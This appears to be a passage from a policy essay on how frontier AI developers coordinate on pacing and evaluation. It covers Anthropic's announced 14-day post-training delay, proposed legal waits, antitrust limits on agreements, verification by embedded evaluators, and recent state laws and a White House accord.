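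Normative expectations are easier to see in the response to OpenAI's announcement. The critics were indignant as well as surprised, and they held the company to the phrase "employee-like access", which had been in use for only two months. Most of them were evaluators, former employees and commentators rather than competing developers. If OpenAI follows a norm here, its reference network includes these people as well as its competitors, and perhaps its remaining staff.

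Anthropic's motives are just as hard to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader may want everyone to slow down because it fears the technology or because it likes being ahead. But Anthropic's commitment to evaluators was unconditional in form, so it was a trendsetter in this practice. It had also worked with METR for a year already, so it knew fairly well what the commitment would involve.

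### Fourteen days alone, ninety together

On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps that Anthropic would take alone. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safeguards were still not good enough. For 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

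Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. So Anthropic proposes to wait at least four times as long if its competitors must wait too. This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer's preference depends on what others do. Participants in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment similarly offered more under a common minimum.

The difference matters if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of models would then be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days after each would add 12 weeks, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Under the proposed law, the delay would total 12 to 18 months.

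The same evidence also fits a company that cares only about profit. Such a company loses little from a short wait, and a long one that binds everybody protects whoever is ahead. Anthropic called the 14 days an experiment, so it may extend the wait before any law requires it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in filings before it sold shares that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares still rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though the blogger notes that index funds had to buy them that day.

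OpenAI responded to these steps with its own proposal rather than simply matching them as it had in September. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

### What stands in the way of an agreement

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look like such a restriction. A safety motive may not excuse it, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected an association's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering.

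Companies therefore take less legal risk when each makes its commitments independently. Anthropic could announce evaluators, and Altman could decide to have them too, without either agreeing to anything. An offer to slow down if a named competitor does the same is riskier, because it invites the competitor to agree. Yet such conditional promises would let cautious companies act without being exploited.

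Companies can defend a common test for their models more easily than a common speed of development. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, so the talks began before Amodei's essay.

Even a legal agreement would be hard to check. Tech Trenches remarks that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see when training starts, so outsiders must take the company's word for the delay. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step toward making promises about pace verifiable. METR now works at both companies and might notice if either broke such a promise. But Anthropic withholds its model designs partly because evaluators may also work for competitors. Apollo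 Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

Some developers will stay outside any agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. If these restrictions slowed Chinese developers enough, American companies could slow down without China's agreement and without being overtaken. The restrictions would also give China a reason to distrust any agreement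 it was later asked to join.

### Where law replaces the condition

Some of these practices are now mandatory in some US states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a safety and transparency law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. A developer covered by the Illinois law needs an audit even if its competitors avoid theirs. For a company that would accept audits only if others did, such a law can also create the expectation that they will, provided the company believes the state will enforce the law against everyone.

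According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported all three laws. It then called for compulsory outside testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei added that companies should assess risks when they begin to train a model or use it internally, and that the authorities should be able to stop either activity. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that obeying it should not protect a careless company from being sued.

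Laws can still allow comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for AI seems to let a company compare its security risks with those of models that anyone can download. They find it less clear whether the company may do the same with safety risks.

The US federal government has so far chosen a voluntary pledge instead. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now runs xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European company. OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

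The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December, officials and the six companies set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Because the dates are shared, each company can expect the others to act at about the same time, which separate pledges would not allow. But each company hires its own auditor and its own board judges whether it has complied, so the accord is more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than the Illinois law.
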